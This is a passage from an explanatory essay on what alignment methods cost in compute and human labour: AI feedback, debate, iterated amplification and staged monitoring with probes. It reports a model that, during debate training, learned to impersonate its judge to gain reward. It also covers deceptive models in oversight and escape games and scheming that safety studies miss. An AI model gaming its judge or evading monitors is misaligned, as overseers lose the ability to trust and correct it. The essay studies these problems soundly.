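The text is cheap to generate. At Opus 5.5's price, writing 300 million tokens once costs $6,000, and a second pass to rewrite them costs as much again, plus the cost of rereading the constitution for each document. The 3 million tokens of advice would cost only about $60 per pass. Training a hypothetical model of 100 billion parameters on the 300 million tokens would take about 125 H100 chip-hours, or $250 at $2 an hour. A person who wrote 500 words an hour for $45 would need 450,000 hours and $20 million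 to write the same 300 million tokens. No developer would have paid that, so compute here is mostly producing text that developers could never have afforded, rather than replacing labour.

All these results come from Anthropic's models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

### Adding text to pretraining, and taking it out

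*Alignment Pretraining* moves the synthetic documents to pretraining, the first stage of training. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters, were trained on 550 billion tokens, and differed only in the material about AI they were trained on. One model received an additional 5.5 billion tokens (about 1% of the total) of synthetic text in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well.

Each test question described a scenario and asked the model to choose between a good and a bad action. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the additional documents chose it 9% of the time. Those documents dealt with the same scenarios as the questions, so the stronger evidence comes from 1,503 other questions that no generated documents covered, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After both models received identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful,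 honest and harmless, the rates on the first set were 34% and 9%. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what a model would do with real tools.

The average score on seven benchmarks of general ability fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the documents were added only near the end of training. The paper calls this a minimal safety tax, but scores on two of them, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning, fell by 11 points each when the documents were used throughout pretraining. Some of the decline may be chance, because there was only one training run for each condition.

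Each run took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, so 1% more text added roughly 200 chip-hours, or $400. Most of the benefit took even less compute. A finished base model trained on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic, made bad choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% for a model trained with the synthetic documents throughout. The extra training takes about 30 chip-hours by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

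Writing the documents takes more compute than training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the largest open models used to write the documents, takes 64 billion FLOP per token. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on that token takes 41 billion. Training a much larger model takes more compute per token than writing does, and the compute for writing becomes negligible if the same documents are enough for that model, which is still unknown.

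The alternative is to remove harmful text. In the same study, a list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents as discussing AI or describing evil machines. Removing them reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, a much smaller improvement than adding documents gave, and doing both worked about as well as adding documents alone. Filtering may still be worth its cost for other purposes, such as keeping dangerous technical knowledge or details of monitoring methods out of a model.

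A list of terms needs almost no compute, but it can't tell a discussion of a danger from instructions for causing it. A developer who wants that distinction has to run a classifier, a small model that sorts documents. If a classifier with m parameters reads a share f of the training text, and the main model has N parameters, the overhead is

f × 2m / 6N = f × m / 3N

of pretraining compute. Take a classifier with 400 million parameters and a main model with 6.9 billion. Reading everything would add 1.9%, and reading only the 9.3% that a word list had flagged would add 0.18%. For a main model with 100 billion parameters, reading everything would add 0.13%. The overhead is larger if the developer filters a much bigger pool of raw text than it trains on, but one filtered collection can serve many models.

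Filtering also reduces the amount of training data available. The filtered pretraining set had only 453.5 billion unique tokens, so the researchers repeated documents from it to reach 500 billion.

### The human work that remains

People still write the principles, and they have become longer. Bai and colleagues used 16 short instructions, while the constitution for Claude that Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* runs to 20,000 words. Writing the principles is skilled work, but its cost doesn't depend on how many answers the model later judges.

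Researchers, who cost more than crowdworkers, also read samples and try to correct the problems they find. Bai and colleagues noticed that too much training made their assistant add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts, and they reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote their training prompts a list of complaints, including that its imaginary users introduced themselves by name and gave far more background than real people do. The team describes trying many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work.

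The hardest work to hand over to AI is catching errors that the judge shares with the model being trained. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when they used the reward model that Anthropic then used for RLHF to select examples of good behaviour in dilemmas. The result was worse than the 15% they got with a separately instructed judge, and they think the reward model was as poor as Claude at judging how to act in those dilemmas. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove, which someone had to know beforehand.

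Simple procedures can reduce some biases in AI judges. When two answers swapped places, PaLM 2's smallest version still chose the same position 56% of the time, and its largest version did so 18% of the time. Averaging the judgments over both orders helps reduce this bias. Judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, and a developer can reduce that bias by using a different judge. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the available judges make.

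The textbook's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements have little noise but more bias. Suppose a judge's scores are wrong by b on average and vary randomly by s. The expected squared error of an average over n judgements is

b² + s²/n.

More labels reduce only the random error, not the bias. If the AI has a bias of 0.1, and people have no bias but a random error of 0.5, then the average of 25 human judgements is as accurate as the average of an unlimited number of AI ones, and adding more human judgements makes it more accurate. Real people have biases too, such as the labellers who rewarded evasive refusals, but their biases are at least the preferences that the training is meant to capture.

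This favours a mixture of human and AI labels. The textbook describes later studies that got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points to methods that use a small amount of good human data to correct plentiful AI labels. Simply combining the two kinds of label may not help, however. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

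Even when AI makes nearly all the judgements, human labour can still account for most of the cost. Suppose a developer needs one million short comparisons and sends 5% of them to crowdworkers. The 950,000 AI labels would cost about $8,600 and the 50,000 human labels $65,000, or 88% of the total. For legal arguments of 3,000 words, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per judgement, a label from Fable 5.2 would cost about 46 cents, against $100 for one from a lawyer. With the same 5% human share, the total would be $5.4 million, compared with $100 million if lawyers did all the labelling, and 92% of it would go to lawyers for 12,500 hours of work.

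## What does debate between AI systems cost?

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that would let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Human judgement gets expensive when work is hard to check, and AI judges can make the same mistakes as the models they supervise. Debate uses compute to generate arguments that are meant to help either kind of judge.

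Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game between two copies of a model. Both copies receive a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which debater said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so a debater gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes.

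Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, which the debaters think decides the matter, rather than compare every feature of both places. A liar has to defend every claim because an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat the idea that lying is harder as a hypothesis about people, because it fails if judges ignore a good rebuttal to something they already believe.

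### The tokens in one debate

In a hypothetical debate, two models argue over a question that takes up 500 tokens, including instructions. They speak at the same time in each of three rounds. Each speech is 150 tokens long, slightly more than the 100-word limit in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Before each speech, a model reads the question and all earlier speeches, then writes 2,000 tokens of private reasoning.

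| | Tokens read | Speeches or verdict | Private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, both debaters | 1,000 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Round 2, both debaters | 1,600 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Round 3, both debaters | 2,200 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Judge | 1,400 | 150 | 2,000 |
| Whole debate | 6,200 | 1,050 | 14,000 |
| One direct answer | 500 | 150 | 2,000 |

The debate uses 21,250 tokens and the direct answer 2,650. If all the models are the same size, the debate takes about eight times as much compute as the direct answer. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the debate costs 33 cents and the direct answer 4.5 cents.

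Rereading accounts for little of this. With R rounds, a question of q tokens and speeches of s tokens, the participants together read

(2R + 1) × q + 2R² × s

tokens. Doubling the number of rounds therefore quadruples the reading of speeches, which would matter for long documents. Here all the reading makes up only 8% of the bill, while private reasoning makes up 86%.

A human judge costs far more than the debaters, whose compute costs 28 cents. Six speeches of 100 words take about three minutes to read, which costs $20 for a lawyer at $400 an hour. If the lawyer would otherwise spend 15 minutes reading the whole legal argument, the debate saves $80 of labour, provided that the verdict is just as good.

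### Debate in training or on every query

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. Once a model has learned to give answers that survive a debate, the developer can stop after the opening answers. In the example above, a million training debates would cost about $330,000, not counting the cost of updating the model. Spread over a billion customer queries, that is 0.03 cents per query. Running the debate on every query would add 28 cents to each, more than 800 times as much.

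A developer might still want some debates after deployment, because honesty learned in training may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the debate running at inference, but without human judges. The developer trusts the answer unless the opposing model points out a flaw. If only 1% of queries were important enough for a debate of the size above, the overhead would fall from 700% to 7% of the compute needed to answer every query directly.

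### What the theory says about the judge's work

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input, which is computer scientists' rough standard for feasible work. A polynomial-time judge who sees one model's answer can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues proved that a debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

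Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are below some 100-digit number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for its lower half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, after about 332 splits. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime. This lets the judge check the count in a few hundred easy steps, when counting the primes directly would be infeasible.

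The proof assumes perfect play, a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice must somehow know all those totals. The theorem limits how much work the judge does, but not how much compute the debaters use.

Doubly-efficient debate also limits the honest debater's compute. If an argument takes T steps to check in full, the honest debater needs on the order of T × log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited compute. The number of human judgements does not grow with T, because one debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for instance, people might judge only whether one excluded study had a methodological flaw.

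This result needs three assumptions. The debater must be able to write out an argument that people could check completely if they had enough time. Both models must be good at predicting what people would judge. Small shifts in human judgement must not change the conclusion much. A number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

The amount of human judgement needed can be large even if it does not grow. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on a disputed step, which would cost $26 million if crowdworkers were paid $1.30 per sample. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and nobody would run the protocol this way, so the theorem is evidence about how the labour scales rather than about near-term costs.

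Later work makes the same trade of compute for labour in a more extreme form. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read. The judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to check any calculation that a circuit of s logic gates can perform. A judge could check a million-gate calculation by reading 23 bits, while one debater writes out a million values. This again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs.

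### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so other forms of debate let the debaters go into detail only where they disagree. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

In a debate between AI systems, refuting a lie can take more compute than telling it. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating, and Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both can quickly test the number and find that the claim is false. But Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains one. To win, Bob must identify a range that does, which may take more compute than anyone has.

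*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding the mistake to Alice, the prover. She splits the argument into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a human judges the last one. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find a large error in those estimates, so she gets little reward.

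An honest prover can win only if it can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is stable, meaning that slightly changing the probabilities of those claims does not overturn the conclusion. An argument that relies on the majority of many independent studies is fairly stable, but one that fails if any of its hundred steps is wrong is not. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which protects against lies but makes it somewhat less useful. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the definition of stability behind the original theorem.

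The guarantee can also take a great deal of compute. Up to a constant factor, the upper bound on the number of calls to the prover's model is

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²,

where q is the number of smaller claims at each level, n the length of the question, d the number of levels and η the tolerated error. Going from two claims per level to five multiplies the bound by 1,280 if nothing else changes, and halving the tolerated error quadruples it. The protocol can still be cheaper than writing out a very long argument in full, but only if the argument splits into a few claims at a time.

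### People as judges

In the earliest experiment, which used no language, Irving and colleagues hid pictures of handwritten digits from a judge program and let two debaters reveal a total of six pixels. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels chosen in debate.

Experiments with language had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about long stories did not help people answer reading questions. In 2023, debates between humans who could read a story hidden from the judge beat a single adviser, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. By 2024, debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges on the same kind of task. But when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge could not otherwise read.

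Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, who gave three speeches each. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. When there were two possible answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but the change was not statistically significant.

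A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still a poor source of training labels, but developers can get better labels by using more labour. Across a larger pool of participants, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so about 3.6 people would have to read a debate for each label kept. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups of two to four people, plus a coordinator, talked for 3 to 10 minutes.

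Replacing human judges with weaker models saves labour, but the debates may then no longer improve accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instead of three brought no significant improvement.

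### One critique instead of a full debate

Most of the gain from debate may come from the first objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with hearing only from the solver. One of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no detectable gain; in both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

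In the pairs that benefited, the critic's opening statement was as useful as the whole debate, so stopping there can save many tokens. In the token example, an answer and a verdict without any debate take 5,450 tokens, the same as ordinary AI feedback. One critique adds 54% to that, whereas the full debate adds 290%. Adding more text from the solver's side does not have the same effect. On programming problems, a second independent solver that defended its own answer made no significant difference for one pair and made the judge worse for another.

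A developer can use a better judge instead of adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, the score without a critic rose from 69 to 81, while the score with a full debate stayed at about 83 or 84. The smaller judge scored 85 with a single critique. A developer with a strong judge therefore has much less reason to use debate.

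### Training the debaters

All the language experiments above used finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The reward for each answer was the average of eight votes by the judge.

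Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy was falling as its reward rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

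Because each answer gets eight votes, the critique would add only about 16% to the compute for answering and judging, assuming the token counts used above and models of equal size. The larger overhead comes from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Using separate models for the two roles would double the memory needed. The study doesn't report these effects in tokens or chip-hours, so the added training compute remains unknown.

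The researchers also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, whether or not it was right. The limit saves tokens but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critique helped only when the judge was weakened. The reply then raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without one, which suggests that extra compute for argument can partly make up for a poor judge. These results come from problems with definite answers, and debate may do worse where correctness is a matter of opinion.

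### When the overseer falls further behind

Spending also depends on how far the system has outgrown its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating G in a particular game and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

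"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested models of different ability in four games, including debate, and estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability. In three-round debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly more successful at misleading them. This result favours spending on a more capable judge.

They then estimated success at a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates, 13.5% of games of social deception, 10.0% of attempts to find hidden malicious code and 9.4% of simulated escapes. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge would succeed in half of debates by guessing. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger, with debate approaching 50%.

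As a judge's accuracy nears 50%, a reliable majority takes many more verdicts. If errors were independent, a judge who is right 60% of the time would need about 65 verdicts for the majority to be right 95% of the time, and a judge who is right 51.7% of the time would need about 2,300. Real errors are partly shared, so even that many might not be enough.

The alternative is to cross the gap in smaller steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. In games that strongly favour the overseer, and where both sides gain equally from general ability, the best number of steps approaches

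gap × ln(10) / 400,

or about 2 steps for 400 points and 12 for 2,000. The cost of supervision would then grow roughly in proportion to the gap, although a developer may already have earlier models to use as the intermediate overseers. In games that favour the stronger system, a single step was best, so paying for more intermediate overseers would not help. The estimates come from models told to play a deceptive role in simplified games, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to oversee.

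## What does it cost to supervise by breaking tasks into parts?

In iterated amplification, a person and many copies of a model work through all the smaller questions on which an answer depends, whereas the judge in a debate follows one disputed line of argument. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks too big for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The person might ask one copy which design costs less, another which serves passengers better and a third what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers.

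Together, the person and the copies should give a better answer than one copy could give alone. Engineers then train a new model to give that better answer directly, a step that researchers call distillation. The person goes on to work with copies of the new model, which can handle harder subquestions, and the cycle repeats. If H is the person and M_t is the model after t rounds, then

M_(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M_t)).

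*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this method to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero searched through many possible continuations to find a better move than its neural network would have picked on its own, then trained the network to pick that move without the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no outside score, so the model has to learn what counts as a good answer from how the person splits questions and weighs the replies.

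### How the number of calls grows

Suppose each question splits into b subquestions, each of those splits again, and so on for d levels. Without distillation, one answer takes

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

calls to the model, which is on the order of b^d. With five subquestions per step and four levels, that is 625 calls at the lowest level and 781 in all. In the last section's example, a direct answer from Claude Opus 5.5 cost 4.5 cents. At that price the whole tree costs about $35, and a fifth level would raise this to $176.

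Human time would cost far more. In 156 of the 781 calls, someone has to split a question and combine the replies. If a lawyer at $400 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, one answer would take 39 hours and cost $15,600. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model to imitate the person's decisions, and consult the real person only on a sample of questions.

Distillation moves the cost from each query into training. A training example needs only one level of splitting, because the current model has already learned to answer the subquestions. In the example above, that takes five calls to answer the subquestions and one to combine the answers. If each of four rounds used 100,000 questions, generating the training examples would take 2.4 million calls and cost $108,000. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so one pass through the 400,000 examples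 would add the equivalent of 1.2 million calls, for a total of 3.6 million.

Training the distilled model takes as much compute as running the full tree of subtasks for about 4,600 queries. Over a billion queries, that training adds 0.36% to the compute needed to answer every query directly, while running the tree every time would add 78,000%.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. The program splits a question about 40 applications into two smaller questions, first where the item is after 20 and then where it ends up after 20 more. The model was never given the correct answers to these questions, although the program could look up simple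 facts, such as where an item goes in a single step. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of others.

The experiments needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If people had supplied the splits and answers for $1.30 each, the price of a crowdworker's comparison, 24,000 splits would have cost $31,200 and ten million answers would have cost $13 million.

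In exchange, the method needed about twice as much compute per question and somewhat more training steps. The system called its models between three and ten times to produce each answer, then trained on that answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much compute as training on them. Training took no longer, because a separate machine produced the answers while it ran.

The experiments cannot show whether people can split real tasks this way, or whether a model could learn to imitate them. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting, but still far fewer than the number of expert answers needed to learn the whole task directly.

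### Summarising books without reading them

OpenAI tried a similar method with people three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

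Labellers worked on one piece of this tree at a time. They either wrote a summary or chose the better of two written by the model, and they judged summaries only against the text in front of them. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's earlier summaries.

| Labeller's task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Reading one passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Writing a summary of it | 4 minutes |
| Comparing two summaries of it | 1.5 minutes |
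| Reading a whole book | Over 12 hours |
| Writing a summary of the book | Over 1 hour |

Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The project's largest training set had about 100,000 summaries and comparisons. In the time it took to produce these, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books, which implies roughly 26,000 hours of work.

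Splitting the book saved time only because the model wrote the rest of the summaries in the tree. If people had written all 200 passage summaries at 6.5 minutes each, one book would have taken them about 22 hours, longer than reading the whole book. Labellers did not need to cover the whole tree, since a model trained only to summarise the opening passages of books and combine those summaries did as well as one trained on all levels.

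The compute grew more slowly than b^d because each level shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The model therefore read between 1.11 and 1.25 times the length of the book, plus the earlier summaries it needed for context. Wu and colleagues did not distil the process into one model. They pointed out that most of the compute went on the lowest level, where the model reads the book itself, so distillation would have saved little.

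The summaries were much worse than human ones on average. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Models can now read a whole book at once, so they no longer need the tree of smaller summaries, but a person still needs it to check a summary without spending 12 hours reading the book.

### How much extra cost is acceptable

Christiano set a strict standard for methods like this one in 2017. An aligned system should be about as capable and efficient as the best system anyone could build by other means, and as systems become more powerful, the extra cost of alignment (A) should approach zero as a fraction of the system's cost without it (C). For example, if A grew in proportion to C^0.9, A/C would halve each time C grew a thousandfold.

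Christiano's main reason for wanting a low cost is that a developer that adopts an expensive method alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Companies or governments would have to agree to adopt it together, and a higher cost would make agreement harder. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that a twentyfold slowdown might be tolerable, while Christiano thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be too much.

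An undistilled tree of 781 calls far exceeds both limits. A distilled model should meet the standard at inference, since only its training differs from an ordinary model's, but *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* leaves open how much compute that training would take. The doubling of compute in the 2018 experiments is well under tenfold, but it would fail the strict standard if the overhead stayed at 100% for models of every size. The increase in total compute depends heavily on how much of the training uses the method. For example, doubling the post-training compute of the smaller OLMo 2 model would add only about 0.5% to its total training compute.

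Distillation, which trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, costs much less than pretraining or the reinforcement learning that gave the stronger model its abilities, according to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. Some ability may be lost. *SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) distilled a group of five models, with 40 billion parameters in total, into a system of 6 billion that splits questions and answers the parts. The smaller system kept 88% of the group's accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, so if the group had answered 80% of questions correctly, the smaller system would have answered about 70% correctly.

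Deep Cogito now uses the full cycle to make models more capable. AI News reports that the company trains each model on what that model discovers through search, and that the model's chains of reasoning are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1. The company says that all its models together, including experiments, cost less than $3.5 million. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* describes post-training with only a fraction of the usual compute. This is good evidence that the cycle is affordable, but weak evidence about alignment, because a search replaces the person who splits the questions.

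### Errors that build up

Suppose each call in the 781-call tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong answer anywhere spoils the result. The final answer is then right 0.99^781 of the time, or 0.04%. In a real tree, a wrong answer doesn't always spoil the result, because whoever combines the answers may notice it. Still, Wu and colleagues found that whole-book summaries scored much lower than any of the separate tasks.

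A developer can reduce errors by asking each question several times. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and a question takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. In the 781-call tree, a lead of two votes would roughly double the compute and raise the chance of a flawless result from 0.04% to 92%.

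Longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. If one vote in ten is wrong, the winning answer at each step must lead by five votes to give a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. For a million steps, it must lead by eight, which takes about ten votes per step. That adds 900% to the compute for a single attempt, which would have no realistic chance of success.

These calculations assume that votes are independent and that answers can match exactly. Two good transit plans will never be identical, so Christiano suggested having three copies discuss their proposals before voting, which takes additional compute. As with AI judges, more votes cannot correct a mistake that most copies share.

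*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI systems that research the safety of their successors. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is not scheming (hiding harmful aims). If each study had an independent 30% chance of missing a scheming model, all ten would miss it about 0.0006% of the time. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and hides the scheming, the chance that they all miss it is at least 10%, however many such studies there are. The paper concludes that current methods of splitting tasks don't provide a satisfactory way to combine related judgements like these.

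Checks between steps can catch some errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that groups of AI agents working independently, without checks, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. The paper attributes the differences in amplification between designs to whether something catches mistakes before they spread. But each check requires another call, which leaves fewer tokens for the work itself.

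### Tasks that do not split

Some tasks lose their meaning when they are split into parts. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Wu and colleagues' model, given only that passage, described it as a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may matter only 200 pages later, and a slow build-up of resentment may consist of moments too small to include in any chapter's summary.

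People can also disagree about the parts. In an experiment by the non-profit Ought (2020), participants who judged a claim without seeing the argument broken down did no better than chance. Judging one step at a time let them tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts similar disagreement in safety research, where someone must still judge how much an experiment matters. Splitting a task helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but we don't yet know whether that holds for safety research.

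Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the result is still good enough to train on, and the trained model can find its own way to solve the problem as a whole. They also point out that organisations regularly outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have.

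Recent experiments with groups of models are less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, groups ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70% worse. Every type of group did at least 39% worse on planning tasks in which each step constrains the next, because coordination used up part of a fixed compute budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that single agents did better on questions that require linking several facts, given the same number of thinking tokens. An unaligned competitor could therefore put the same compute into one long chain of reasoning and get a better answer, though a person might find it harder to check.

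Other methods are meant to avoid the tree. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, and reports support for this from experiments with people and AI models. If each level adds one critique, four levels take five calls instead of 781. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) leaves the task whole and asks specialists only to rule out answers within their own fields. This is easier for them but provides much less information. With ten equally likely answers, ruling one out gives 0.15 bits and naming the right one gives 3.3 bits, so a developer would need at least 22 answers ruled out to learn as much as from one correct answer.

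A third option is to keep the tree but send only the uncertain parts to people, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests. If 5% of the 781 questions went to crowdworkers at $1.30 each, the 39 judgements would cost $51, more than the $35 of compute for the whole tree. The same judgements from lawyers, at $100 each, would cost $3,900.

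## What does monitoring a working AI system cost?

A monitor uses compute for as long as the system it watches is running. If a second model of the same size read everything the first one wrote, monitoring would roughly double the compute needed for inference. Large developers avoid this by checking in stages. A detector that uses very little compute checks everything, a model that uses more compute investigates what the detector flags, and people see only the few cases that still look serious.

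### How a staged monitor works

The cheapest detectors reuse calculations that the model has already done. At each layer of its network, a model turns every token into a few thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then estimates the probability that the text is harmful as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant.

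Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate the compute needed to monitor a model with 27 billion parameters. The model itself uses about 54 billion FLOP per token. A probe that reads all 46 layers adds about 377,000 FLOP per token, or 0.0007%, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters adds about 8 billion, or about 15%.

The later stages cost far more per task but handle far fewer tasks. With three stages, the average cost of monitoring a task is

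c₁ + s₁ × c₂ + s₁ × s₂ × c₃,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of checking one task with the detector, an investigating model and a person. The detector passes on a share s₁ of all tasks, and the investigator passes on a share s₂ of those.

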